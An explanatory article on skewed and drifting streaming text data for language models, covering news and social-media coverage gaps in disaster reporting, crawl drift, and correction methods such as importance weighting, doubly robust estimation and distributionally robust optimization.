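# How language models cope with skewed or unrepresentative streaming data

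## What skewed streaming data is and how it reaches a language model

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, using a very large body of text, and people then use it to answer questions, sort documents or write summaries. Much of the text that goes into such a system arrives continuously, as web crawls, news articles, social media posts and users' prompts. It includes far more from some sources, and about some places and periods, than others. A model can therefore perform well on the text it receives but badly on subjects that its users care about and the text rarely covers.

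### Streams, target populations, skew and drift

The vocabulary of streaming data comes from an older branch of machine learning that dealt with sensor readings, prices and network traffic. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (Souza, dos Reis and colleagues, 2020) defines a data stream as an ordered sequence of observations made over time. Storing all of it is impractical, each item must be handled as it arrives, and the composition of the data may change, so that old items become useless or even harmful. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for measuring uncertainty, describes the strictest version, in which the learner gets one item at a time and must adapt continuously. Text for language models tends to arrive in batches, such as a new crawl or a week of news, so a looser definition fits it better, in which a stream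 is text that arrives over time and that a system uses before the rest has arrived.

The target population is the set of events, people or questions that the system ought to serve, whether or not they appear in the stream. Souza and colleagues describe a mosquito trap with a sensor that records the flight of each insect that enters. Other insects stay outside, so the record is a sample of a larger set that may never be observed. One species is also inactive from dawn to dusk, so the trap collects almost nothing about it during those hours, although conditions keep changing. News coverage has similar gaps, since a flood that no reporter writes about leaves no article.

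A stream is skewed when its make-up differs from that of the target population by time, source or place. Drift is a change over time, either in the stream's make-up or in the right answers. A stream can have one without the other. If nine in ten flood reports have come from the same region for twenty years, while floods were equally common elsewhere, the stream is badly skewed but has not drifted.

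Groundsource, a dataset of past floods that Google researchers extracted from news reports, is skewed by time and place. It covers 2000 to the present, and *Introducing Groundsource* (Zlydenko, Mayo and Cohen, 2026) shows the number of flood records rising with the volume of digitized news, with the most records from 2020 to 2025. Anyone who read the records as a plain history of flooding would mistake some of the growth in online news for growth in floods. The dataset is skewed by place because news reports are denser in cities. *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026) gives this as the reason the researchers started with urban areas when they trained a forecasting model on the dataset.

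Data can be skewed by source when some kinds of website block crawlers more often than others. Website owners use a file called robots.txt to list what automated crawlers should leave alone. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared these files on reputable news sites and on sites that an independent rating organisation had marked as unreliable. Of the reputable sites with such a file, 60.0% blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. A crawler that obeys the files will therefore collect a smaller share of good reporting than the web contains. The study doesn't show how much smaller, because it examined the files and not any company's training data. The skew has also changed over time, as the figure for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023.

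Drift can come from changes in how text is collected, as well as from changes in the world it describes. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, examined three training collections drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They found the sharpest yearly change in 2017, when the number of distinct web hosts doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. Common Crawl widened its coverage that year to pages within two links of the million most popular domains, so at least part of the jump came from the change in collection.

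### Three kinds of change

Researchers distinguish changes in the data by whether they affect P(x), P(y given x) or both. P(x) is how common each input x, such as a post or a question, is in the data. P(y given x) is how likely y is to be the right answer to x.

| Kind of change | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), the mix of inputs | P(y given x), the right answer to each input |
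| Change in answer frequency | P(y), how common each answer is | P(x given y), what cases with that answer look like |
| Concept drift | P(y given x), the right answer to the same input | Sometimes P(x) |

*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) illustrates covariate shift with two social media platforms. A given post probably expresses the same sentiment on either platform, but the platforms carry different mixes of posts. Concept drift occurs in quiz questions whose answers change over time. In *SituatedQA*, a dataset by Zhang and Choi (2021), the answer to who made the most three-point shots in the NBA is Reggie Miller for 2005 and Ray Allen for 2014.

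A change in answer frequency is harder to recognise, because it can look like concept drift. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of pandemics, which raise the chance that a patient with given symptoms has the disease. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 80% of infected people and 10% of everyone else have a cough. If 1% of the population is infected, a person with a cough has about a 7.5% chance of being infected; if 20% is infected, the chance is about 67%. The best guess for the same input has reversed, although the disease produces the same symptoms as before. An example of true concept drift would be radiologists labelling a certain hazy pattern on chest X-rays as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and as COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

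A change in where users live can also look like concept drift. Zhang and Choi give the question "Which COVID-19 vaccine was the first to be authorized by our government?", to which the right answer is AstraZeneca in South Korea and Pfizer in Australia. If a service gains many Korean users, the same question will appear in its logs with a new right answer. But if the user's country is treated as part of the input, only the mix of countries has changed, which is covariate shift. Retraining on the latest answers would make the model wrong for Australian users, whereas giving it the user's country would let it answer both groups correctly.

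In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) consider the general case in which an unrecorded variable, such as the user's country, influences both the inputs and the answers. When the distribution of that variable changes, all the changes in the table can appear at once, even though the relation between inputs and answers stays the same for each value of the variable. Real streams are probably full of such variables, so the categories in the table describe what an observer with particular data would see. The type of change also affects what an observer can detect. If the mix of inputs stays the same and only the right answers change, no comparison of unlabelled data will show it, as Souza and colleagues point out.

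Authors do not agree on what to call these changes in the data. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) lists more than half a dozen terms for a change in answer frequency, including "label shift" and "prior probability shift". *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) notes that a change in the mix of inputs is commonly called "virtual concept drift".

### Four routes into a model

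**Further pretraining.** Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model's weights adjust to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens. Developers can later resume it on newer text. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) did this with six models whose weights are public, using web pages crawled after each model's original data ended. The pages came from an English collection filtered for educational value, so they already differed from the web as a whole. The collection also keeps duplicates across crawls, so a page that stays online can count several times. Skew in further pretraining data ends up in the model's weights, where it is hard to find or remove.

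**Fine-tuning on user prompts.** Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on examples of the behaviour a developer wants, typically prompts paired with good answers. Developers often reuse prompts from real users. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studies what happens when later prompts differ from those because they come from a different time, group of users or place, such as when a model tuned on prompts from Tokyo is used in California. The study's prompts come from WildChat, a collection whose makers offered free access to OpenAI's models in return for consent to use the data. People who accept such an offer may well ask for different things than paying customers do.

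Fine-tuning data can influence a model's answers to very specific questions, such as what year it is. According to *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), the model's answer settles on 2023 during fine-tuning, and 2023 is the most common year in the fine-tuning data. That data also ended around 2023, so the match alone does not show how much of the effect comes from the year's frequency and how much from its recency.

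Skewed streaming data can reach a language model through its context window, even if its weights don't change. The context window is the limited amount of text a model can take into account when it produces an answer. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program fetches documents and puts them into this window with the question. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Can Structural Cues Save LLMs?*, fill the window with seven days of news and move it forward one day at a time. In their example of the Dixie Fire, a Californian wildfire, the latest development has fewer articles than an older one, so a model that favours whatever the window mentions most will give an outdated number of injured people. The model may also wrongly include "8 firefighters" from articles in the same window about another blaze, the Bootleg Fire.

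A language model can also turn text into statistics. For the Groundsource dataset, Google's Gemini model separated news articles about actual floods from warnings and policy debates, worked out dates from phrases such as "last Tuesday", and identified streets and neighbourhoods. The dataset contains 2.6 million flood records from more than 150 countries. In manual checks, Zlydenko and colleagues found 60% of the extracted events accurate in both place and time and 82% accurate enough to be useful. These checks cover only events that made it into the dataset. In the conference abstract *Groundsource*, Zlydenko, Mayo and colleagues (2026) concede that a news-based method brings "recency-, population-, and coverage-bias".

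Counting adds another error. The obvious method is to classify every document and count the results, but González and colleagues explain that the classifier's bias carries over into the count. If there are more false positives than false negatives, the count is too high. Better classification fixes this error but can't account for floods that never reached the news.

### Why a test on the stream misses the gap

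Suppose floods are equally common in regions A and B, but 900 of 1,000 flood reports come from A and 100 from B. A classifier labels each report by whether the flood damaged homes. It is right on 95% of the reports from A and 70% of those from B.

On the stream, the model gets 855 + 70 = 925 reports right, or 92.5%. Each region makes up half of the target population, so accuracy there is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%. A's share is 0.4 higher in the stream than in the target, and accuracy is 25 points higher on A than on B. Multiplying these two differences gives the ten-point gap. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists this pattern, in which the same groups appear in different proportions, as sub-population shift.

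Suppose the developer sets aside 200 reports at random as a test set. About 180 will come from A and 20 from B, so the expected score is again 92.5%. A bigger test set would bring the result closer to 92.5%, not to 82.5%. Splitting the score by region would help if the reports carry a region label, but with only 20 reports, the score for B would have a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The developer would also still need a source outside the stream, perhaps river gauges or satellites, to learn that the regions deserve equal weight. The developer could then apply importance weighting, which counts each example in proportion to how much more common its kind is in the target population than in the stream.

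Even the 82.5% figure assumes that the model is as accurate on B's unreported floods as on its reported ones. If every report describes a different flood, A had at least 900 floods and B had as many, so at least 800 of B's floods went unreported. The 70% figure comes only from the 100 that were reported. If the unreported floods struck villages with their own place names and dialect, accuracy on them could be much lower, and no calculation on the stream would reveal this.

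A randomly held-out test set gives an unbiased estimate of a system's performance on new cases only if those cases come from the same distribution. Thomas and colleagues describe an early handwriting competition in which census workers wrote the training examples and high-school students wrote the official test. Systems with under 1% error on held-out census workers' writing did substantially worse on the students' writing.

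Google's flood forecasts are a working counterpart to the two regions. *How does the Urban Flash Flood Model Work? (Beta)* explains that Google evaluates the model on flood events from the same dataset that supplied its training data, but from separate times and places. The distortion can run the other way here, because when the model predicts a real flood that no newspaper covered, the test counts it as a false alarm. A manual audit of 100 alerts per continent confirmed that many of these false alarms were real floods. To estimate how many major floods the model catches, Zlydenko and Cohen used a separate international disaster list. They left out countries with fewer than ten listed events, and many African countries, including some that need this outside check, have too little independent data for a sound estimate.

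### What robustness means

A system is robust to skew if it stays accurate on the target population when its stream has a different make-up, even as the stream drifts. Reddy and colleagues use a similar standard for what they call out-of-distribution generalization, which requires performance to hold both on data like the training data and on data from elsewhere. A flood classifier that improved on region B by becoming much less accurate on region A would not meet this standard.

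Coping with skewed data is different from resisting deliberate attack. González and colleagues mention "adversarial shift", in which someone alters images imperceptibly to mislead a classifier. An attacker picks the inputs that do the most harm. Skew can occur without an attacker, and all 1,000 flood reports may be honest and correct. Checking each one for tampering would then find nothing, because the fault lies in their proportions.

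Treating groups equally is a separate aim from being accurate on the target population. If 90% of floods did happen in region A, the classifier's 92.5% would be its true accuracy on the target population, but its accuracy for people in region B would still be only 70%. Conversely, a classifier that scored 75% in both regions would treat them alike but be less accurate than the original on the evenly divided population. The two aims can also conflict during training. Reddy and colleagues argue that a model often predicts better when it learns relationships specific to each environment, but they warn that this can be undesirable where those relationships carry sensitive or biased information about people.

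## Measurements of what text streams over-report and leave out

Researchers measure skew by comparing a stream with a second record of the same events or people, such as a disaster catalogue or a census. Drift is easier to measure, because an earlier part of the stream can serve as the reference. Either kind of reference may have gaps. If the compilers of a disaster catalogue rely partly on press reports, they will tend to miss the floods that newspapers missed, which makes the newspapers look more complete than they are.

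### Changes over time

Thomas and colleagues used 2013, the first year in each of their three training collections, as the reference year. FineWeb-Edu runs to 2025, Nemotron-CC to 2024 and DCLM-Baseline to 2022. Each collection's makers filtered Common Crawl differently, so a trend in all three is unlikely to come from one filter.

For each year, the researchers measured the mix of word classes (nouns, verbs and so on), the mix of topics and the average embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance from 2013 grew almost every year on all three measures. Documents also became longer and easier to compress.

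A distance between average embeddings has no natural unit, so Thomas and colleagues compared the drift within a single collection with the distances between collections. The drift was roughly as large as the gap between DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC in 2013, and half as large as the gap between FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline. Replacing old pages with recent ones may therefore change the data about as much as switching to a differently filtered collection. The drift also affects training, since models that the researchers trained on a single year predicted text from nearby years best.

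It is harder to tell how much of this drift happened on the web itself, because the 2017 jump coincided with Common Crawl's wider coverage. If a crawler visits 1,000 news sites one year and adds 1,000 online shops the next, and each site supplies the same number of pages, shopping goes from nothing to half of the collection even though the web has not changed. Restricting the comparison to hosts that appear in every year would remove this effect, but it would also exclude sites that really were new and so understate how much the web had changed.

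Changes in filtering seem a less likely explanation. The average quality scores of the pages in FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline stayed nearly constant, and the quality mix in Nemotron-CC changed materially only in its last two years. A filter could still have favoured different kinds of page in different years without moving the average, but the steady averages show no change large enough to explain a decade of drift.

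AI-written text probably contributed in recent years. Thomas and colleagues ran an AI-text detector on FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC. The estimated probability of AI authorship was flat until OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, then rose sharply. Four expressions associated with chatbots, including "delve" and "rich tapestry", followed the same pattern. Neither measure can establish whether AI wrote a particular page, since detectors make mistakes and people use these expressions too. The timing makes AI writing a likely cause of the rise, but AI writing can't explain the earlier drift, which had been under way since 2013.

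Incomplete collection can also look like a loss of public interest. For *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained*, Ahmed (2026) used the Internet Archive's saved web pages to gather 403 headlines about measles in Bangladesh, nearly all from the 2026 outbreak. The count fell from 172 in May to 32 in June, partly because the archive adds recent pages gradually and did not yet hold all of June's pages.

The tone of the headlines was also misleading. The share of negative headlines rose from 80% in May to 88% in June, while the official count of suspected cases fell from a peak of 1,277 a day in May to 981 by mid-June. Ahmed thinks the tone followed cumulative deaths, which were still rising. Using the tone to estimate new infections would have wrongly indicated that the outbreak was still growing.

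### Disasters in the news

In *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events Such as Disasters*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2025) took 188 natural disasters and 282 terrorist attacks from the first half of 2020 and looked for matching news. The disasters came from EM-DAT, an international disaster database, and from US Geological Survey earthquake records. The attacks came from the Global Terrorism Database. They searched about 42 million articles in English, Spanish and French from Media Cloud, a platform that gathers articles from outlets around the world.

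The matching method, FAME, first selects articles published within seven days of the event's start that contain a word for the type of event and a place name from the country. GPT-3.5-turbo then answers a question about each article's title and first three sentences, such as whether they discuss a recent storm in India. The method linked 27,441 articles to the 470 events.

To check the matches, the researchers paid people to label thousands of articles. On English articles, FAME averaged 94 out of 100 on F1, a score that falls when a method accepts wrong articles or misses right ones. A keyword method adapted from earlier research averaged 79, and for some events most of the articles it accepted were wrong. The labelled articles had all passed FAME's first filter, so the score does not count relevant articles that the filter missed. The researchers tried longer keyword lists but found no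 additional matches.

The median event had 13 articles in English and none in French, while the most covered event had 2,405 in English alone. Death tolls explain only some of this variation in coverage. The eruption of the Taal volcano in the Philippines killed one person, according to the catalogue, and received 2,617 articles across the three languages. Cyclone Amphan killed 26 people in Bangladesh, and its effects there received 1,437 articles.

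Cai and colleagues used regression, a method for estimating how an outcome varies with several factors at once, to study which countries' disasters got more US coverage. The number of deaths was the strongest predictor, and disasters in countries with a higher gross domestic product also got more coverage. After accounting for those factors, they found no significant difference for Africa or Europe as continents. In their data, a disaster in Nigeria had to kill ten times as many people as one in Russia to get equal US coverage, and a terrorist attack had to kill 21 times as many.

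These figures are lower than an older and better-known estimate. As Cai and colleagues report, Eisensee and Strömberg found in 2007 that a disaster in Africa needed 40 times as many deaths as one in Eastern Europe to get the same coverage on US television. De Brito, Madureira and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing socio-economic climate impacts from text data*, give a ratio of 45 for Africa against Europe in Western media. The 40-fold and tenfold ratios aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that the gap has shrunk. The older study covered television from 1968 to 2002, including two decades of the Cold War, when American audiences were especially interested in Eastern Europe. It also compared whole regions, whereas the tenfold ratio compares two countries.

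If national wealth drives coverage, correcting the skew by giving all African articles the same extra weight would help well-covered African countries as much as neglected ones. But many African countries are also poor, and with only 128 countries in the US analysis, the effects of continent and wealth are hard to separate. The lack of a significant difference for Africa is therefore weak evidence that location makes no difference.

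Countries seem to cover terrorist attacks more when they trade more with the country attacked. This pattern appeared in all three languages in the analysis of several reporting countries. Cai and colleagues also call trade the strongest predictor of US coverage of attacks, but they do not mark that estimate as statistically significant in their results.

Weaknesses in the catalogues affect these results. EM-DAT draws partly on press agencies, and the Global Terrorism Database relies on open media sources, so an attack that no outlet reported would be missing from both the news and the catalogue. Earthquake records depend little on reporters because they come from instruments. Some events also had no death count, so the researchers filled in the average. When they looked up 20 disasters without a count, they found evidence of deaths for about half and an exact number for only three. The period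 was also unusual because the spread of COVID-19 dominated the news.

*How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands* (Madureira, Niekler and colleagues, 2026) compared German news about landslides abroad with two references that have different weaknesses. EM-DAT lists landslides that had serious recorded effects, while a World Bank hazard map gives model estimates of how many landslides each country has in an average year.

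The researchers used Gemma 4, a language model run on their own computers, to sort newspaper articles from 2000 to 2024. The model first classified each article by whether it reported an actual landslide, then listed the countries involved. They tested it on 450 hand-labelled articles. About 87% of the articles it accepted were relevant according to the labels, and it found 97% of the relevant ones. When the researchers reread its 40 false positives, they judged only five to be truly irrelevant. Its list of countries matched the human list exactly in 87.5% of cases.

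This performance did not carry over to hazards such as cold waves and droughts. One plausible reason is that a landslide usually happens at a particular place and time, whereas a drought can last for months and cross several borders. An article may also mention a drought only as background to a story about food prices. Madureira and colleagues advise against reusing the prompts on other data without careful testing.

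Errors in locating articles could be skewed too. De Brito and colleagues warn that standard software for finding places in text covers wealthy and English-speaking regions better than others. Madureira and colleagues have not yet checked whether Gemma's mistakes are more common for some countries. A few misplaced articles would hardly affect Italy's total of 4,991, but they could make up most of the apparent coverage of a country that German newspapers rarely mention.

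The final dataset had 54,806 articles but only 25,294 different texts, because newspapers often print the same report. The researchers grouped the articles into 4,567 "news events", each a run of coverage about one country that ended when five days passed without an article. The daily number of articles rose in recent years, perhaps partly because the news database had grown. The number of news events did not clearly rise, which suggests that counting events instead of articles can reduce a skew towards recent years.

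The table compares the news events with the two references. Each figure is a percentage of the worldwide total in its column.

| Countries | German news events | EM-DAT landslides | World Bank estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 35.9% | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Asia | 31.8% | 53.1% | 57.5% |
| Africa | 6.3% | 9.4% | 4.2% |
| High-income countries | 47.8% | 17.0% | 28.0% |

Europe's share of landslide news in German newspapers is more than four times its share in either EM-DAT or the World Bank's estimate, and Asia's share is far below both. The newspapers under-report Africa's landslides compared with EM-DAT but over-report them compared with the World Bank's estimate, so using only one reference would have led to a conclusion about Africa that the other contradicts.

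The references disagree partly because they count different things. EM-DAT has strict conditions for entry, such as at least ten deaths, while German newspapers may report a small landslide that blocks a road in the Alps. Some of Europe's excess over EM-DAT therefore comes from smaller landslides that EM-DAT leaves out. The World Bank model should cover landslides of every size, but its estimates may be wrong for any given year. Canada ranks twelfth in the model but has only one entry in EM-DAT. Many of its landslides may occur where nobody lives, and whether the target population should include them depends on what the system is for. A geologist would want them included, but a relief agency might not.

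### People who post during disasters

The people who post on social media differ from the people who live through disasters, even though anyone with an account can report a flood without an editor choosing to cover it. Social media has been the main source for research on the effects of disasters. Of the 64 studies that de Brito and colleagues reviewed, 45 used social media and 13 used news articles.

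*Who Makes Trends?* (2017) compared about 1.7 million US Twitter users with the national census. It used Face++, a face-analysis service, to estimate each user's race, gender and age. Young people were over-represented, and middle-aged and older people were under-represented. The proportion of Asian users was about four times their proportion in the population.

The census is a strong reference because it aims to count everyone, but its respondents state their own race, whereas the study used software to estimate it. About two thirds of the users were labelled White. If the software mistook one White user in ten for Asian, that error alone would add roughly seven percentage points to the Asian share, which is more than the whole Asian share of the population implied by the study's figures. The categories also differed, since the study's White, Black and Asian groups add up to 100% of users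 and leave no separate group for Hispanic people.

*Beyond What Is Visible* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2022 study by Chen and colleagues found White users over-represented in Twitter discussions of disasters and Hispanic and Black users significantly under-represented. The differences varied by region.

Findings on income appear to conflict, even for the same storm. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2019), in *Social and geographical disparities in Twitter use during Hurricane Harvey*, studied 76 counties in Texas and Louisiana in 2017 and found that communities with better social and geographical conditions generally had higher disaster-related Twitter use. Fan, Esparza and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial biases in crowdsourced data*, studied 84 areas of Houston during Harvey and 57 cities in North Carolina during Hurricane Florence. They found that attention followed population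 and was independent of median income, education, language and unemployment.

Both results can be correct, because the studies measured different things. Zou and colleagues examined how much communities used Twitter. Fan and colleagues counted tweets that named a place, wherever the author was. If a volunteer in a rich suburb tweets that a poor neighbourhood needs boats, the tweet counts towards the poor neighbourhood's total even if none of its residents has posted. A stream can therefore contain many mentions of a place but few posts from the people who live there.

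Fan and colleagues counted place names because fewer than 1% of tweets carry a geotag, the coordinates that a phone can attach to a post. Research based on geotags describes only the few users who leave that function on. Counting place names captures many more tweets, but it misses those that don't name a location, such as a resident's "our street is under water".

Attention followed a power law in population, y ≈ x^β, where x is a place's population, y is the number of tweets about it and β is below 1. With a hypothetical β of 0.8, a city with ten times a town's population would get about 6.3 times as many tweets, so it would dominate the stream but have fewer tweets per resident. Which place counts as over-represented depends on the target population. The town is over-represented if every resident should count equally, and the city is if every place should be covered equally well. Fan and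 colleagues also found that attention varied widely among sparsely populated places, so some small towns will get very few tweets even where the average relation predicts more.

The evidence that rural residents are under-represented is clearer in the broader literature. De Brito and colleagues conclude that social media over-represents younger and urban people, and Ma and colleagues describe rural communities as less visible during disasters.

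### How data access and filtering add to the skew

Researchers rarely see everything that people post. They request posts through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program ask another for data, and the platform decides what data to supply and how much to charge. De Brito and colleagues say past studies often used Twitter and its Chinese counterpart Weibo partly because access was easy before the end of what they call the "free API era". To study the January 2025 wildfires in Southern California, Ma and colleagues obtained posts from X, formerly Twitter, through the commercial service Brandwatch.

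The wildfire study shows how much can be lost between the platform and the final dataset. The listed search terms, such as "wildfire" and "CAfire", are all in English, so the search would probably miss many residents who wrote only in Spanish. It returned 131,268 posts. The researchers then removed duplicates and kept only posts they could assign to a city with matching data on people's movements, which left 28,267, or about 22%. For posts without a geotag, they used a language model to infer the location from the text, or fell back on the location in the user's profile.

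Any of these steps can change who is represented. If the final dataset contains too few posts from a poor town, its residents may have posted little, used words the search didn't include, or left out their location. Comparing the dataset with the census would reveal the shortage but not its cause. To test whether the API supplied a fair sample, a researcher would need the complete set of matching posts, which the platform controls.

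The remedy depends on why residents are missing from the data. More search terms would help include residents who posted in Spanish, and better location software would help include those who didn't name their town, but neither would help with people who never posted. Ma and colleagues designed a method that supplements data for cities with few posts by borrowing from similar cities, but they acknowledge that it cannot recover the views of residents who are absent from the platform.

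## Theory: when correcting for skew can work

If developers know how a stream's make-up differs from that of the target population, they can often correct for the difference without collecting new data. How well the correction works depends on what they know in advance, and some gaps cannot be corrected.

### Importance weighting

Let p(x) be how common an input x is in the stream, and q(x) how common it is in the target population. The loss, ℓ(x), is a number that measures how wrong the model is on x. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the identity behind importance weighting:

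average loss on the target = Σ q(x) ℓ(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × ℓ(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the stream, with each example weighted by w(x) = q(x)/p(x), so a developer can work out the loss on the target population from stream examples alone.

Two conditions must hold for the correction to work. The first is covariate shift, which means that the right answers for a given input are the same in the stream and the target. If they differed, ℓ(x) would differ too. The second is overlap, which means that the stream must give some probability to every kind of input that the target population contains. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) states this condition formally.

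In the flood example, region A supplies 900 of 1,000 reports and region B supplies 100, but each region has half of the floods. Each report from A gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.556, and each report from B gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The classifier labelled 855 of A's reports and 70 of B's correctly. After weighting, these count as 475 and 350, a total of 825 out of 1,000. This changes the estimated accuracy from the stream's 92.5% to 82.5%, the correct figure for the evenly divided population.

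The correction costs precision, because 100 reports now determine half of the result. The effective sample size measures the cost:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.556² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360

The weighted reports are about as informative as 360 reports drawn at random from the target population, assuming all reports are equally noisy. If B supplied only 1% of the reports, each of B's reports would have a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would be about 40. A single mislabelled report from B would then move the estimated accuracy by five points.

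If B supplied no reports, its weight would be 0.5/0, which is undefined. A program that averaged the available reports would return A's 95%, with no sign that half of the target population was missing. More reports from A would make that estimate look more precise without correcting it.

When the weights are very uneven, a partial correction may be more accurate than a full one. Zhang and colleagues raise each weight to a power between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction). With a power of 0.5, the effective sample size in the flood example rises from 360 to 800, but B counts for only a quarter of the result, and the estimated accuracy is 88.75%. The best power depends on things the developer doesn't know, such as how noisy the data are, so Zhang and colleagues average the predictions of models fitted with several powers. They also show that linear regression doesn't need weighting if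 the model's formula can describe the true relation exactly, since every power then leads towards the same fit.

Most text has no label as convenient as a region, so developers have to estimate the weights. *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered Importance Sampling* (Grangier, Fan and colleagues, 2024) sorted web text into clusters of similar passages. It counted how often each cluster appeared in a small sample of the target text, such as medical papers, then drew web text for training at the same rates. This method assumes that passages in the same cluster are alike whether they come from the web or the target.

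The model trained for medicine predicted 97.3% of the medical test text better than a model trained on unweighted web text did, but it predicted 95.9% of the general web text worse. Weighting moves a model's limited capacity towards the chosen target, so choosing the wrong target can do harm.

### Doubly robust estimation

Weights can be wrong, for instance if the developer misjudges each region's share of floods. Doubly robust estimation adds a second model, g(x), which predicts the first model's loss on each input. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, write the estimate as follows:

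target average of g(x) + stream average of w(x) × [ℓ(x) − g(x)]

The first part is a prediction for the target population, and the second uses labelled stream examples to correct that prediction. The total is right on average if either g or the weights are right. The table shows this for the flood classifier, with accuracy in place of loss. The wrong version of g predicts 90% accuracy in both regions, and the wrong weights are all 1.

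| Predicted accuracy, g | Weights | Prediction + correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 90 − 7.5 | 82.5% |
| Right | Wrong | 82.5 + 0 | 82.5% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 + 2.5 | 92.5% |

When both are wrong, the estimate can be as misleading as the unweighted test. The method also requires unlabelled inputs from the target population, such as a representative set of flood descriptions not yet sorted by damage. If the stream has no reports from B, g can still produce a number for B, but only by extrapolating from A, and there are no labelled examples from B to check it against.

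### Preparing for the worst plausible mix

When the developer doesn't know the target's make-up at all, they can use distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which trains the model to minimize its loss on the worst mix of data within some plausible set. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) studies the group form, in which the set contains every possible mix of groups the developer has defined. The worst mix always consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so training concentrates on that group.

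Suppose a second flood classifier is right on 88% of A's reports and 80% of B's. Group DRO would select it over the original, which scored 95% and 70%, because its accuracy in its worst region is higher. It is also more accurate on the evenly divided population, at 84% against 82.5%. But if 90% of floods happened in A, choosing it would reduce accuracy from 92.5% to 87.2%.

Group DRO needs a group label on each training example, but not on the inputs the model receives in use. Other versions of DRO use no groups and instead guard against any mix of data within a set distance of the stream. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a common version gives examples exponentially more weight as their loss rises. A few garbled or mislabelled texts can then dominate training.

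This is a particular problem for language models, because the sentences that are hardest to predict include nonsense. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019) found that guarding against the worst selection of individual sentences could favour invalid sentences over valid ones, so it grouped sentences by topic instead. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to discard a fraction of the examples with the highest loss. On a skewed stream, this could remove useful examples, since reports in a rare dialect may have high losses too.

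Some versions don't need labels. *Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) describes one that averages only the largest losses in each batch and another that finds groups automatically from the model's representations of the text. Neither is sure to pick out examples or groups that correspond to neglected places or periods.

| Method | What the developer needs in advance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
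| Importance weighting | How common each kind of case is in the stream and the target, with some examples of each | A few examples can dominate |
| Doubly robust estimation | Estimated weights, a model of the loss and unlabelled target inputs | Fails if both estimates are wrong |
| Group DRO | A group label for each training example | May sacrifice accuracy for a group that is rare in the target |
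| DRO with a distance limit | How far the target may differ from the stream | Outliers can dominate |

The strength of the correction also matters in DRO. According to *STaR-DRO* (2026), overly aggressive settings concentrate training on a few groups, while overly weak settings give almost the same result as ordinary training.

### Whether weights still matter in large networks

The identity behind importance weighting concerns the loss of a given model, so it does not guarantee that training on a weighted loss will produce a different model. Byrd and Lipton tested this by weighting the two classes differently in classification tasks, using ratios from 256:1 to 1:256 on images of cats and dogs. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after enough passes through the data, most of the resulting models were indistinguishable from unweighted ones.

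The same thing happened with text when BERT, an early language model, learned to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning. But with the more extreme weights, the effect took over 100 passes through the data to settle, and developers typically fine-tuned BERT for three or four. The finding therefore applies mainly to training that continues long after the model fits its data.

Weights matter when a model can reduce some errors only by making others. A small flood classifier might have to get some of A's reports wrong to get more of B's right, and a weight of 5 would change which errors it makes. A large network can learn to label all 1,000 reports correctly. The loss on each report is then close to zero, so multiplying it by 5 makes little difference. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of this.

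Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, traced the failure of importance weights to the usual loss functions, which shrink exponentially as a model becomes more confident in the right answer. Weights kept their effect with losses that shrink more slowly, so network size alone does not explain the failure.

Byrd and Lipton found two other remedies. L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameter values, restored some of the weights' effect, but the strength of the correction then depended on the size of the penalty as well as on the weights. Removing examples from the larger class also changed the model's predictions. For the flood stream, that would mean training on 100 reports from each region and discarding 800 from A.

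Group DRO has the same weakness, as Sagawa and colleagues found when they trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Many contradictions in the training data contain words such as "never", so a model can learn to rely on those words. The researchers divided about 206,000 examples into six groups by the right answer and whether such a word appeared, and the smallest group had 1,521.

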